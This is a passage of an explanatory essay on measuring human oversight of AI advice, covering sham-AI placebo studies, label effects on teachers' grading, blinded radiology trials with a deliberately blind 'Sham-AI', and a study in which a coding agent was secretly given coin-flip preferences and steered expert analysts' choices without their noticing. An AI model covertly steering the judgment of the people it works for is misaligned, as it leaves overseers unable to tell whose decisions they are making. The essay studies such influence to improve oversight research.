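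Kloft and colleagues argue that participants were not just trying to please the experimenters, because even those who were told the AI would harm their performance did better with it. This argument has some force, but participants could still have guessed that people who build an AI want it to work. The comparison between the positive and negative descriptions is also flawed, because Kloft and colleagues tested most of the negative group before the positive group instead of assigning people at random.

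In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people only the negative description and asked what they expected, without having them do the task. Those who could continue without understanding the description expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who first had to pass a quiz on the description expected about 3 more, a difference that could not be distinguished from zero. The second group still expected to be faster and better overall with the AI, but less so than the first. Some of the optimism in the laboratory may therefore have come from people who had not understood the negative description.

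### Later attempts with an ordinary mouse

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) is the clearest recent study that failed to find an effect on performance. In the study, 28 students clicked on targets of different sizes at different distances. Every student used the same mouse in three conditions: with no AI, with an AI that supposedly predicted and corrected their movements, and with an AI that supposedly adjusted the cursor using a sensor on their other hand. The experimenters staged a small connection error to make the AI seem real.

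Expected performance rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale for the ordinary mouse to about 5.6 for both AI versions. Actual performance hardly changed. The main measure, which combined speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second for the ordinary mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 for the AI versions. Error rates were between 8% and 9%, and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably. In interviews, though, many students described the predictive version as smoother or faster, and one said it required smaller hand movements.

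This does not refute Kloft and colleagues, because 28 people are far too few to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 550 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Von Felten and colleagues also cite Hsu and colleagues (2025), who likewise found little placebo effect in a study of settings for social media feeds. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that people were more satisfied with a feed when they had controls that did nothing.

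A placebo effect on performance may therefore exist, but it is probably small in tasks like these. The effect on expectations is much larger and appears in all of these experiments. Experimenters who judge an oversight tool by asking people whether it helped them can expect favourable answers even if the tool does nothing.

None of these sham AIs proposed an answer, so people had nothing to accept or reject, and *h* and *r* are undefined. The experiments measure whether believing they have help changes how well people do the task themselves. Such a change can distort a measurement of error detection. If belief raises an overseer's own accuracy *q* from 72% to 75%, the own-knowledge floor 2*q* − 1 rises from 0.44 to 0.50. An experimenter who measured *q* in people working without any AI would then mistake the extra 0.06 for error detection. Belief could also lower *q* by making people careless.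 According to Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, people with high expectations of a sham augmentation technology made riskier decisions.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Another design keeps the recommendation the same and changes only its stated source. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The score was too low in the harsh version, where four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair score was 8. It was too high in the lenient version, where only one answer was correct and the fair score was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and Goulas and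 colleagues measured how far it was from the fair score.

| Suggested score | Fair score | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw averages differ by only 0.20, or 14%. Adjusting for characteristics such as the teachers' subject, county and experience raises the difference to 0.30. Dividing that by the distance under the human label gives the headline figure of 22%.

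When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this part of the experiment alone cannot rule one out. A test on both versions together showed that the label's effect differed between them.

Most of the error remained when teachers thought the score came from a colleague. If every final grade lay between the suggested score and the fair one, the harsh score had a weight of 0.46 under the human label and 0.53 under the AI label. These weights are probably too high, since some teachers might have given less than 8 anyway, and no group graded the exercise without a suggested score. The lack of such a group doesn't affect the comparison between labels, because Goulas and colleagues assigned the labels at random.

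The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying their choice. The effect also seemed larger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals for some groups overlap.

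Labeling an advisor "AI" does not always make people rely on it more. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller (2023) in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they used its advice.

### Why a label cannot measure error detection

A checklist showed the teachers which of the student's answers were right, so they could work out the fair score by counting. Goulas and colleagues therefore describe their result as deference to the source, not as a measure of oversight under realistic uncertainty. The checklist is useful for that purpose because difficulty in marking the exercise can hardly explain why a teacher left a harsh score in place.

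Every suggested score was also wrong, so the experiment has an equivalent of *r* but none of *h*. A teacher could have done very well either by distrusting every AI score and always marking the work from scratch, or by accepting good scores and correcting bad ones.

Asking people whether they noticed errors does not solve this problem. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of participants who were warned about errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others. Among those who said they had noticed errors, estimates of how common they were were similar, at 24% of the AI's recommendations in the warned group and 21% in the unwarned group. The warning may have helped people see errors, or it may have made them more willing to say yes when asked.

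To find out whether a label affects error detection, an experimenter must put each label on both right and wrong advice. Suppose calling the advisor an AI raises acceptance of right advice by *x* and acceptance of wrong advice by *y*. Then *h* rises by *x*, *r* falls by *y*, and *J* changes by *x* − *y*. If *x* and *y* are equal, the label has only increased deference.

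## Sham AI in blinded medical trials

A sham AI in a medical trial usually has to propose answers, unlike the shams in the experiments on expectations. Doctors expect diagnostic software to mark suspicious places on a scan and would soon notice if it never did. The main example is IDEAL, a Chinese trial of software that looks for brain aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in arteries that can burst and cause a fatal bleed.

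*Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to enrol 6,450 adults having a CT scan of the arteries in the head at 25 hospitals. Radiologists read half of the scans with the real system, True-AI, and half with Sham-AI, and neither they nor the patients know which is being used. Shi and colleagues describe the study as the first double-blind randomised trial of AI in radiology. Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, which has the same title, lists 21 hospitals instead of 25, a start in May 2024 and completion in December 2026. No results have appeared yet.

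In most earlier trials, doctors knew whether an AI was helping them. Shi and colleagues argue that such doctors may rely on the AI too much or feel pressure to outdo it. They may also work differently because they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Blinding should make these influences equal in both arms, though it can't remove them.

### An AI that finds almost nothing

Shi and colleagues trained the real and sham models on the same 16,422 scans but used a different strategy for the sham. They wanted the sham to have almost no sensitivity (the share of patients with an aneurysm in whom it marks one) but normal specificity (the share of patients without an aneurysm in whom it marks nothing). They then tested both models on 1,810 other scans.

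| | True-AI | Sham-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by patient | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Sensitivity, by individual aneurysm | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Specificity, by patient | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Both models therefore raise a false alarm in about one healthy patient in five, but True-AI finds far more aneurysms. Sham-AI finds very few, as would a program that marked the arteries at random, so the positions of Sham-AI's marks are about as informative as a random advisor's recommendations.

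### A display that shows only new marks

The trial shows radiologists only some of the AI's marks, which prevents them from noticing that Sham-AI misses obvious aneurysms. A junior radiologist first reads the scan without help and enters the position of each aneurysm they find. The software then shows only the AI marks at other positions. The junior radiologist checks these marks and may change the diagnosis, and then a senior radiologist reviews the case and issues the report.

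Suppose the junior radiologist has found the patient's only aneurysm. True-AI will usually have found it too, while Sham-AI will have missed it. The display adds nothing in either case, so the radiologist cannot tell whether the AI found the aneurysm.

The two models look different only when the junior radiologist has missed something. Shi and colleagues expect 120 of every 1,000 patients to have an aneurysm. If the junior radiologist misses it in 42 of them, and True-AI performs at its usual rate, it will find about 39 of the 42 and raise false alarms in about 185 healthy patients. Sham-AI will find about one and raise false alarms in about 176. Roughly one in six of True-AI's alerts would then be right, against almost none of Sham-AI's. (This ignores false marks in patients who do have an aneurysm.)

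The software assigns patients, not radiologists, to the two models, so each radiologist sees alerts from both. Only about one alert in ten would be right. Radiologists who learn this from experience may trust the alerts less than they would in a hospital that used only True-AI, and dismiss some of True-AI's correct marks. The trial would then understate how much the real system helps.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

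Shi and colleagues plan to check the blinding with an index from Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*. Researchers ask people which arm they think they are in and let them answer "don't know". For each arm,

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

The index is 1 if everyone guesses right, −1 if everyone guesses wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Researchers usually count anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding.

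Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the index in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, a study in which senior radiologists reviewed diagnoses from newborns' brain scans without knowing whether a junior radiologist or an AI had made them. The senior radiologists guessed the source correctly in 407 cases and wrongly in 378, and said they did not know in 734. The difference between correct and wrong guesses was 29 out of 1,519 cases, which gives an index of 0.02 for both arms together. The index for each arm was within about 0.03 of zero.

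*Towards a proposal for assessment of blinding success in clinical trials* (2009) notes that clinical researchers more often than not overlook checks of whether blinding succeeded. The 2010 version of CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials, dropped its request for these checks because of theoretical doubts and a lack of evidence that they help.

IDEAL illustrates one difficulty, which is that the index can rise because a system works well, even if nothing is wrong with the blinding. A radiologist who recognises a missed aneurysm at a mark can be almost certain that the mark came from True-AI. On the figures above, this happens in at most 4% of True-AI's cases. If radiologists guess right in those cases and at random in all others, the index is at most 0.04, although the trial's result depends on those cases. The radiologist recognises the aneurysm before working out the arm,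 so the knowledge comes too late to affect that diagnosis.

### Whether the sham does harm

Unlike a sugar pill, which has no active ingredient, a sham AI gives wrong advice. If that advice makes radiologists perform worse than they would alone, comparison with the control arm overstates the real system's benefit.

Shi, Hu and colleagues tested this before the trial with 28 radiologists from seven hospitals and reported the results in *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* (2025). The radiologists read scans of 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms, using the real system for half of the scans and the sham for the rest. After a break, they read the scans again with the models swapped. On these scans, the real system had a sensitivity of 96% and the sham 0%.

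With the sham, the radiologists' sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than when they worked alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.8). Their specificity fell by the same amount. Shi and colleagues had chosen a noninferiority margin of 5 points, meaning they would accept the sham as harmless enough if they could rule out a larger loss. They could, and they concluded that the sham had not compromised the radiologists' performance. However, the interval also excludes zero, so the radiologists did do slightly worse after seeing the sham's suggestions.

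Each of the 28 radiologists read scans from 50 patients with aneurysms, for a total of 1,400 readings. Working alone, they found the aneurysm in 823 readings (59%). After seeing the sham's suggestions, they changed 44 of the 823 correct readings to wrong ones and 7 of the 577 wrong readings to correct ones, a net loss of 37 correct readings (2.6% of the total).

The sham had found none of the aneurysms, so its marks cannot explain the 7 corrections. Radiologists evidently change some answers just by looking again, and a few of the 44 losses may have the same cause. Adding a group that took a second look without any suggestions would show how many, much as hiding the numbers does in experiments on advice.

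Taking the loss at face value, the published differences combine as follows.

| Comparison | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Real AI against sham AI | +20.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Sham AI against no AI | −2.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Real AI against no AI (the two rows added) | about +18.1 points | about −2.6 points |

About an eighth of the apparent gain in sensitivity comes from the sham lowering sensitivity in the control arm. The share could be larger in IDEAL, where Shi and colleagues expect a sensitivity of 65% with Sham-AI and 75% with True-AI. A 2.6-point loss from the sham would account for about a quarter of that difference.

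The result for specificity is more misleading. The real system probably makes radiologists diagnose more aneurysms that are not there than they would without AI. It does not seem to reduce specificity when compared with the sham, because the sham raises about as many false alarms.

### False alarms and false reassurance

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that false alarms mislead radiologists. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI, with at least four weeks between the two readings. The AI raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans.

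Kim and colleagues looked at how readers rated the places that the AI had wrongly marked. The three least experienced readers said there was certainly no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI's marks. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI scan rose from 9 to 21. Among the three board-certified radiologists without a neuroradiology certificate, ratings of "certainly not" fell from 18 to 14, which was not a significant change. The three certified neuroradiologists gave 19 such ratings both with and without the AI.

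The effect is probably smaller in IDEAL. Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the scan, and first showed them five examples of correct marks to build trust. IDEAL's radiologists make their own diagnosis first, and a senior colleague reviews it. But junior radiologists write the initial reports in IDEAL, and false alarms affected inexperienced readers most.

A sham can also do harm by marking nothing. Given the figures above and the 90% specificity that Shi and colleagues expect in the control arm, a patient whom the junior radiologist calls healthy still has about a 5% chance of having an aneurysm. If True-AI adds no mark, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and the radiologist can reasonably move on. If Sham-AI adds no mark, the chance rises slightly, to about 6%, but the radiologist has no reason to be less reassured than with True-AI.

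Radiologists may even read less carefully from the start if they expect software to check their work. True-AI would then catch many of the aneurysms they missed, and Sham-AI would not. The trial would count those aneurysms as a benefit of True-AI, although a radiologist working alone might have found them. Kim and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. Average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the AI, many readers assumed that the developers had tuned it to miss very little, and some said it encouraged complacency. Sensitivity still rose from 0.88 to 0.97 because the AI was good at finding aneurysms. The study did not test what happens when readers relax and the AI finds nothing.

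Shi and colleagues acknowledge the ethical concern that a sham could increase diagnostic errors. As a safeguard, they will compare each hospital's reporting rate for aneurysms and other lesions with its rate in the three months before the trial, and stop to investigate if the rate falls by more than 5%. If they pool the two arms in this comparison, as would be natural in a blinded trial, extra findings with True-AI could hide a drop in findings with Sham-AI.

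### An earlier sham in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for polyps, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Wang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned patients at a hospital in Sichuan to a detection system or a sham system (*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, 2020). The system's output appeared on a second monitor that the doctor could not see. An observer did the same job as IDEAL's display by watching this monitor and telling the doctor about alerts, but, according to Shi and colleagues, only when the doctor had not already found the spot.

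Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham. The odds ratio was 1.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.79.

Wang and colleagues had also run an open trial, in which doctors knew whether they were using the AI. *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening* gives its detection rates as 29.1% with the AI and 20.3% without. The benefit was 8.8 percentage points in the open trial and 6.5 in the blinded one. The benefit may have been larger in the open trial partly because doctors knew they were using the AI. But chance could easily produce a gap of 2.3 points between two trials of about 1,000 patients each. The trials also differed in another way, because doctors in the open trial received the alerts directly instead of through an observer.

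Most later trials have not used a sham, and their results vary. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. For the three systems with the best-supported results, detection rates were 15% to 26% higher than without AI, a range that includes the 23% increase over the sham in the 2020 trial. By contrast, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without. Even when a trial is blinded, a benefit found in one hospital may not appear in another.

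### Switching the AI off instead

The simplest control is to turn the AI off and tell the doctors it is off. Bercean, Birhala and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT*, did this at a Romanian hospital where radiologists already used an AI to estimate how much of a patient's lungs COVID-19 had affected. For a random half of the scans, the software replaced its analysis with a notice that AI help was unavailable. Radiologists overestimated the affected share by 9.5 percentage points on average on the 38 scans without the AI and by 1.0 point on the 38 scans with it.

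With this control, nobody receives bad advice, and a hospital can learn how reports would change without the software. But the radiologists knew when they were missing a tool they were used to, so they may have made their own estimates with more or less care than usual.

A sham would have solved that problem but created another. Software that estimates a percentage has to show a number every time, whereas an aneurysm detector can flag nothing on most scans. Even a random number would probably pull radiologists' estimates towards it, as random advice does in psychology experiments, so an inert sham may be impossible for this kind of task.

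The improvement could also have come entirely from radiologists copying the AI's estimates, which had a typical error of only 4.2 points. Bercean and colleagues deliberately did not track how much each radiologist used the AI.

The hospital behind IDEAL also plans to use ordinary care as the control in its next trial, IDEAL 2. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trial of AI-Assisted CTA Detection for Intracranial Aneurysms*, describes a comparison of AI-assisted and standard reading in more than 14,400 patients at over 72 regional hospitals and lists no sham.

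### A trial that complete deference would pass

True-AI will count as a success in IDEAL if radiologists' sensitivity is higher with it than with Sham-AI and their specificity is not 5 or more points lower. Radiologists could meet both conditions without catching any of the AI's errors.

Suppose that clinicians working alone have a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%, and that they accept every mark the AI shows them. With True-AI, their sensitivity rises to at least 93%, while false alarms reduce their specificity to about 71% (0.90 × 0.79). With Sham-AI, their sensitivity is about 66% and their specificity about 72%. True-AI passes because its sensitivity is much higher than Sham-AI's and its specificity is only one point lower. The comparison between the arms would not reveal that specificity had dropped in both, and neither would the safety check, which checks for a fall in the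 number of findings. A reader of the results could still spot the drop, because Shi and colleagues expect a specificity of about 90% in both arms.

A sham comparison therefore shows whether the real system's marks help radiologists find more aneurysms. Researchers need *h* and *r* for those marks to show whether radiologists can tell good marks from bad ones.

The 2025 results give rough estimates of both for the real system. Working alone, the radiologists missed the aneurysm in 577 readings. At its usual sensitivity of 96%, the real system would have marked about 554 of these. A gain of 18.1 points over 1,400 readings is about 253 extra detections, so *h* is about 0.46. In healthy patients, the system raised a false alarm 18% of the time, while the radiologists' specificity fell by about 2.6 points. They therefore accepted about 14% of false alarms, which makes *r* about 0.86 and *J* about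 0.3.

The own-knowledge floor is close to zero here, because the radiologists had already called nearly all of these patients healthy. Without marks, they would have found almost none of the missed aneurysms and added almost no false ones. A *J* of 0.3 therefore suggests that they judged the marks with some success and did not simply accept them, but also that they rejected more than half of the correct marks on aneurysms they had missed.

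IDEAL could replace this estimate with an exact figure, because the researchers will have the junior radiologist's first diagnosis, the AI's marks, the final report and a reference diagnosis from an expert panel. But the outcomes they list do not include how often radiologists accept right and wrong marks. The display also never shows radiologists that the AI disagrees with an aneurysm they have found, so the trial cannot test whether they would stand by a correct diagnosis that the AI disputes.

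Lin and colleagues' study of newborns' brain scans comes closer to a test of error detection, because it replaced the AI with a less accurate source. Senior radiologists changed 20.7% of the junior radiologists' diagnoses and 5.5% of the AI's. Their final diagnoses agreed with the reference in 97.9% of cases when they reviewed the junior radiologists' diagnoses and 97.5% when they reviewed the AI's. If they had deferred, the junior radiologists' additional errors would have remained. But no group of senior radiologists diagnosed the same cases without a suggested answer, so those in the study may have relied on the scans and paid little attention to the suggestions.

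## Expert analysts working with an agent whose preferences were set by coin flip

The aneurysm trials have a reference diagnosis for each patient, so researchers can count mistakes. Much professional work has no reference answer. Two competent statisticians can analyse the same data by different methods and reach different conclusions without either making an error. An AI doing this kind of work can steer the result without making an error that its overseer could catch.

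In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far an AI coding agent steers expert analysts' judgment calls. They set the agent's preferences by coin flip, so its opinions were random, but it was otherwise a capable assistant. They wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, as they explain in their summary, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

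### The task and the hidden instruction

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing caused another. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service. About 40% of its members had enrolled, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The board's test was whether the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not said how to measure productivity.

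The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the two options for each:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost.
- **Comparison method:** difference-in-differences, which compares how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or levels adjustment, which compares the farms directly and corrects for known differences between them.
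- **Coverage:** the effect on enrolled farms only, or on the full membership.
- **Weighting:** every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily.

Both options were defensible in each case, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each analyst and each decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, describes the agent's hidden instruction. The agent had to treat the assigned option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and defend it with the strongest case the data could support. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its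 position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that nobody suspected the researchers had assigned the agent's opinions. He also notes that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from picking an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result, and registering late weakens that protection. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as the main one here.

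Another 11 recruits chose to work without the agent. Blinded reviewers found severe errors of method or code in the work of 6 of these 11, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But they are not a proper no-advice control group, because people who turn down an AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who accept one. With only 11 people, the true error rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The main result does not depend on this group, since it compares two groups of analysts whose agents had opposite preferences.

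### Why a coin flip works without a correct answer

With no correct answers, *h*, *r* and *J* are undefined. What an experimenter can still measure is whether the coin changed the analyst's choice. Let *a* be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent leans towards A, and *b* the share who choose A when it leans towards B. The effect of the lean is *E* = *a* − *b*. If half of the agents lean each way,

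agreement with the lean = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = (1 + *E*)/2

This has the same form as (1 + *J*)/2, the accuracy of an overseer whose advisor is right half the time. Agreement measures the agent's influence because a coin flip set its preferences, just as accuracy measures the overseer's discrimination when a coin flip decides whether the advisor is right.

The analysts' prior views do not affect their expected agreement with the agent. Suppose 90% of them would use yield per hectare whatever the agent said. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.9, *E* is zero, and expected agreement is half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%. Shared training and habits can make analysts agree with one another, but they cannot raise expected agreement with preferences set by coin flip. Chance could not plausibly explain a large excess either. Over roughly 200 decisions, it would take agreement above 57% in only about one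 experiment in 40.

Watching people use an ordinary agent could not show whether the agent influenced their choices. Cornelißen reports that when the agent had no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts working with that agent made the same choices, they might have followed it, or they and the agent might have learned the same conventions.

### What the analysts chose

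Across the four analytical choices, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time. The estimated effect of the lean was 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 60 to 83. The two figures are consistent, since (1 + 0.72)/2 is 0.86, but the estimated effect is the better measure of influence. If no analyst deliberately went against the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the agent leaned, and matched the lean half the time by chance.

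| Choice | Agreement with the lean | Effect implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison method | 82% | 64 points |
| Coverage | 81% | 62 points |

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended the rollout, compared with 36% when it leaned against. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points (*p* = 0.069). They also tested whether the lean led people to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points (*p* = 0.110). Neither result meets the usual standard for significance, and fifty people are too few to show whether effects of this size are real.

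Analysts had less left to decide by then, because they could simply compare their estimate with the board's threshold. But the agent had already influenced that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, for an estimated effect of 53 points. The 6% is a baseline for how often people change their minds without opposition, like the second estimate without advice in judge-advisor experiments. The coin decided whether the agent would disagree, so stubborn analysts were no more likely to end up in one group than the other. But the sample is small,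 and analysts who state a view early may be unusual.

More often, the analyst had not stated a view for the agent to overturn. Cornelißen reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of decisions, probably before many analysts had formed their own. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

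### Whether expertise protects against the lean

Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), from the same month, seems to suggest otherwise. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

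The two results are compatible. Iqbal's experts were looking for invalid work, which can be found through scrutiny. In the coin-flip trial both options were valid, so an analyst could check every line of code and find nothing to object to. Cornelißen makes the same point about reviews that cover only errors. The trial also had little chance of detecting a benefit from expertise, because all 50 analysts had passed a test of causal inference and 90% called themselves proficient or expert. None of them knew the farming cooperative's business, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views on how to measure productivity.

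When many analysts use the same model, its influence can make their conclusions agree. Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices, and that a shared agent always leans the same way with an effect of 72 points. Then 86% would choose the agent's option each time, and two analysts would make the same four choices about a third of the time, instead of one time in sixteen. A client who commissioned both analyses might take their agreement as independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, though, because the agent was instructed to argue for one side, and an agent without that instruction might push its defaults less.

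### What the analysts said about their reasons

After the task, analysts filled out a questionnaire on why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

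The questionnaire is weak evidence that the analysts did not know where their views came from. An analyst asked why they used difference-in-differences will naturally give a statistical reason, even if they remember that the agent suggested it. A statistician who learned the same argument from a textbook would not usually cite the textbook. Omitting the agent matters more when a manager or client reads the explanation and takes it as a sign of independent judgement.

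The coin flip shows that these explanations were incomplete. An analyst may sincerely believe the argument for difference-in-differences, but would probably have chosen levels adjustment and argued for it if the coin had landed the other way. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes a similar case, an anchoring experiment in which estate agents valued property from listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

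Of the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been right, since the agent had only a modest direct effect on that last step. Analysts were about equally confident whether or not they had followed all of the agent's leans. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), those who had followed every lean averaged 71, and those who had departed from at least one averaged 73.

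### Persuasion or compliance

Analysts might follow the agent's preference because its argument convinced them, or because they accepted whatever it proposed. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations in their trial, writing that participants may have been "persuaded or went along". One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. When the agent then argued for a different option on two of the decisions, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation," which doesn't show whether they found the agent's argument better than their own or just wanted to get on with the job.

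The difference between persuasion and compliance matters for oversight because a persuaded analyst has at least examined the argument and might have rejected a bad one, while a compliant analyst defers and would have accepted it. But persuasion in this trial was not especially reassuring. The analysts heard a good case for one side and seldom asked for the other, and they would have been just as persuaded of the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

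Separating persuasion from compliance requires removing the reasons from the advice, and making the advice more persuasive would not distinguish the two explanations. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that compared an AI advisor with a hidden objective to one that also used established influence tactics. This design measures the added effect of those tactics.

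### A lean with no reasons, or with empty ones

Herdağdelen and colleagues could have added two arms. In one, the agent would state its preference without giving a reason: "I would use difference-in-differences here." In the other, it would add what psychologists call a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content: "I would use difference-in-differences here, because that is the method I would choose for this comparison."

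The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer with Blank and Chanowitz, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter asked people at a photocopier if they could go first, and gave no reason, a real one (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). For five pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. For twenty pages, the empty reason did no better than no reason (24% each), while 42% agreed with the real one.

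People therefore seemed to examine the reason only when the favour was large enough to matter. The evidence is thin because each small-request group had only about 15 people, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. If the pattern holds for analysts, empty reasons should persuade them most on choices they regard as minor technical details, such as how to weight farms, and least on choices they know will decide the outcome.

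Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the idea to computers in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people in three groups used a prototype that recommended food with no explanations, empty ones or real ones. People given empty explanations reported about as much trust in the system as people given real ones. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and people who report trusting a system may not follow its advice.

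In the coin-flip trial, the two extra arms would each give a value of *E*. The table shows three invented patterns, all starting from the 72 points already observed.

| Real reasons | Empty reasons | No reasons | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 70 | 68 | Analysts follow the lean itself |
| 72 | 70 | 25 | Analysts respond to the presence of a reason, not its content |
| 72 | 27 | 25 | Analysts respond to the content of the argument |

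The first pattern would be harder to interpret than it looks. Experts know the textbook case for difference-in-differences, and a bare suggestion may remind them of it, so they could persuade themselves without hearing an argument from the agent. They can also reasonably accept an unexplained suggestion from an agent that has done good work so far. An arm in which the agent states its lean but makes the best case for both options would help. If arguments move analysts, hearing both sides should reduce *E* sharply, while analysts who merely comply should still follow the lean.

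Empty reasons are also hard to deliver convincingly. A stranger at a photocopier says one sentence, but an analyst can ask the agent to explain itself, and will become suspicious if an otherwise capable agent gives circular answers. The analyst might then distrust the whole system, which would lower *E* for a reason unrelated to the missing argument. Experimenters could make empty reasons as long and technical as real ones, then ask participants afterwards whether anything seemed odd.

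The trial would also need to be much larger. Based on the width of the published interval, it would need about 190 analysts in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point difference between real and empty reasons. Giving each analyst real reasons for some choices and empty ones for others would require fewer people, but the contrast would make the empty reasons easier to spot.

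## Advisors made wrong on purpose

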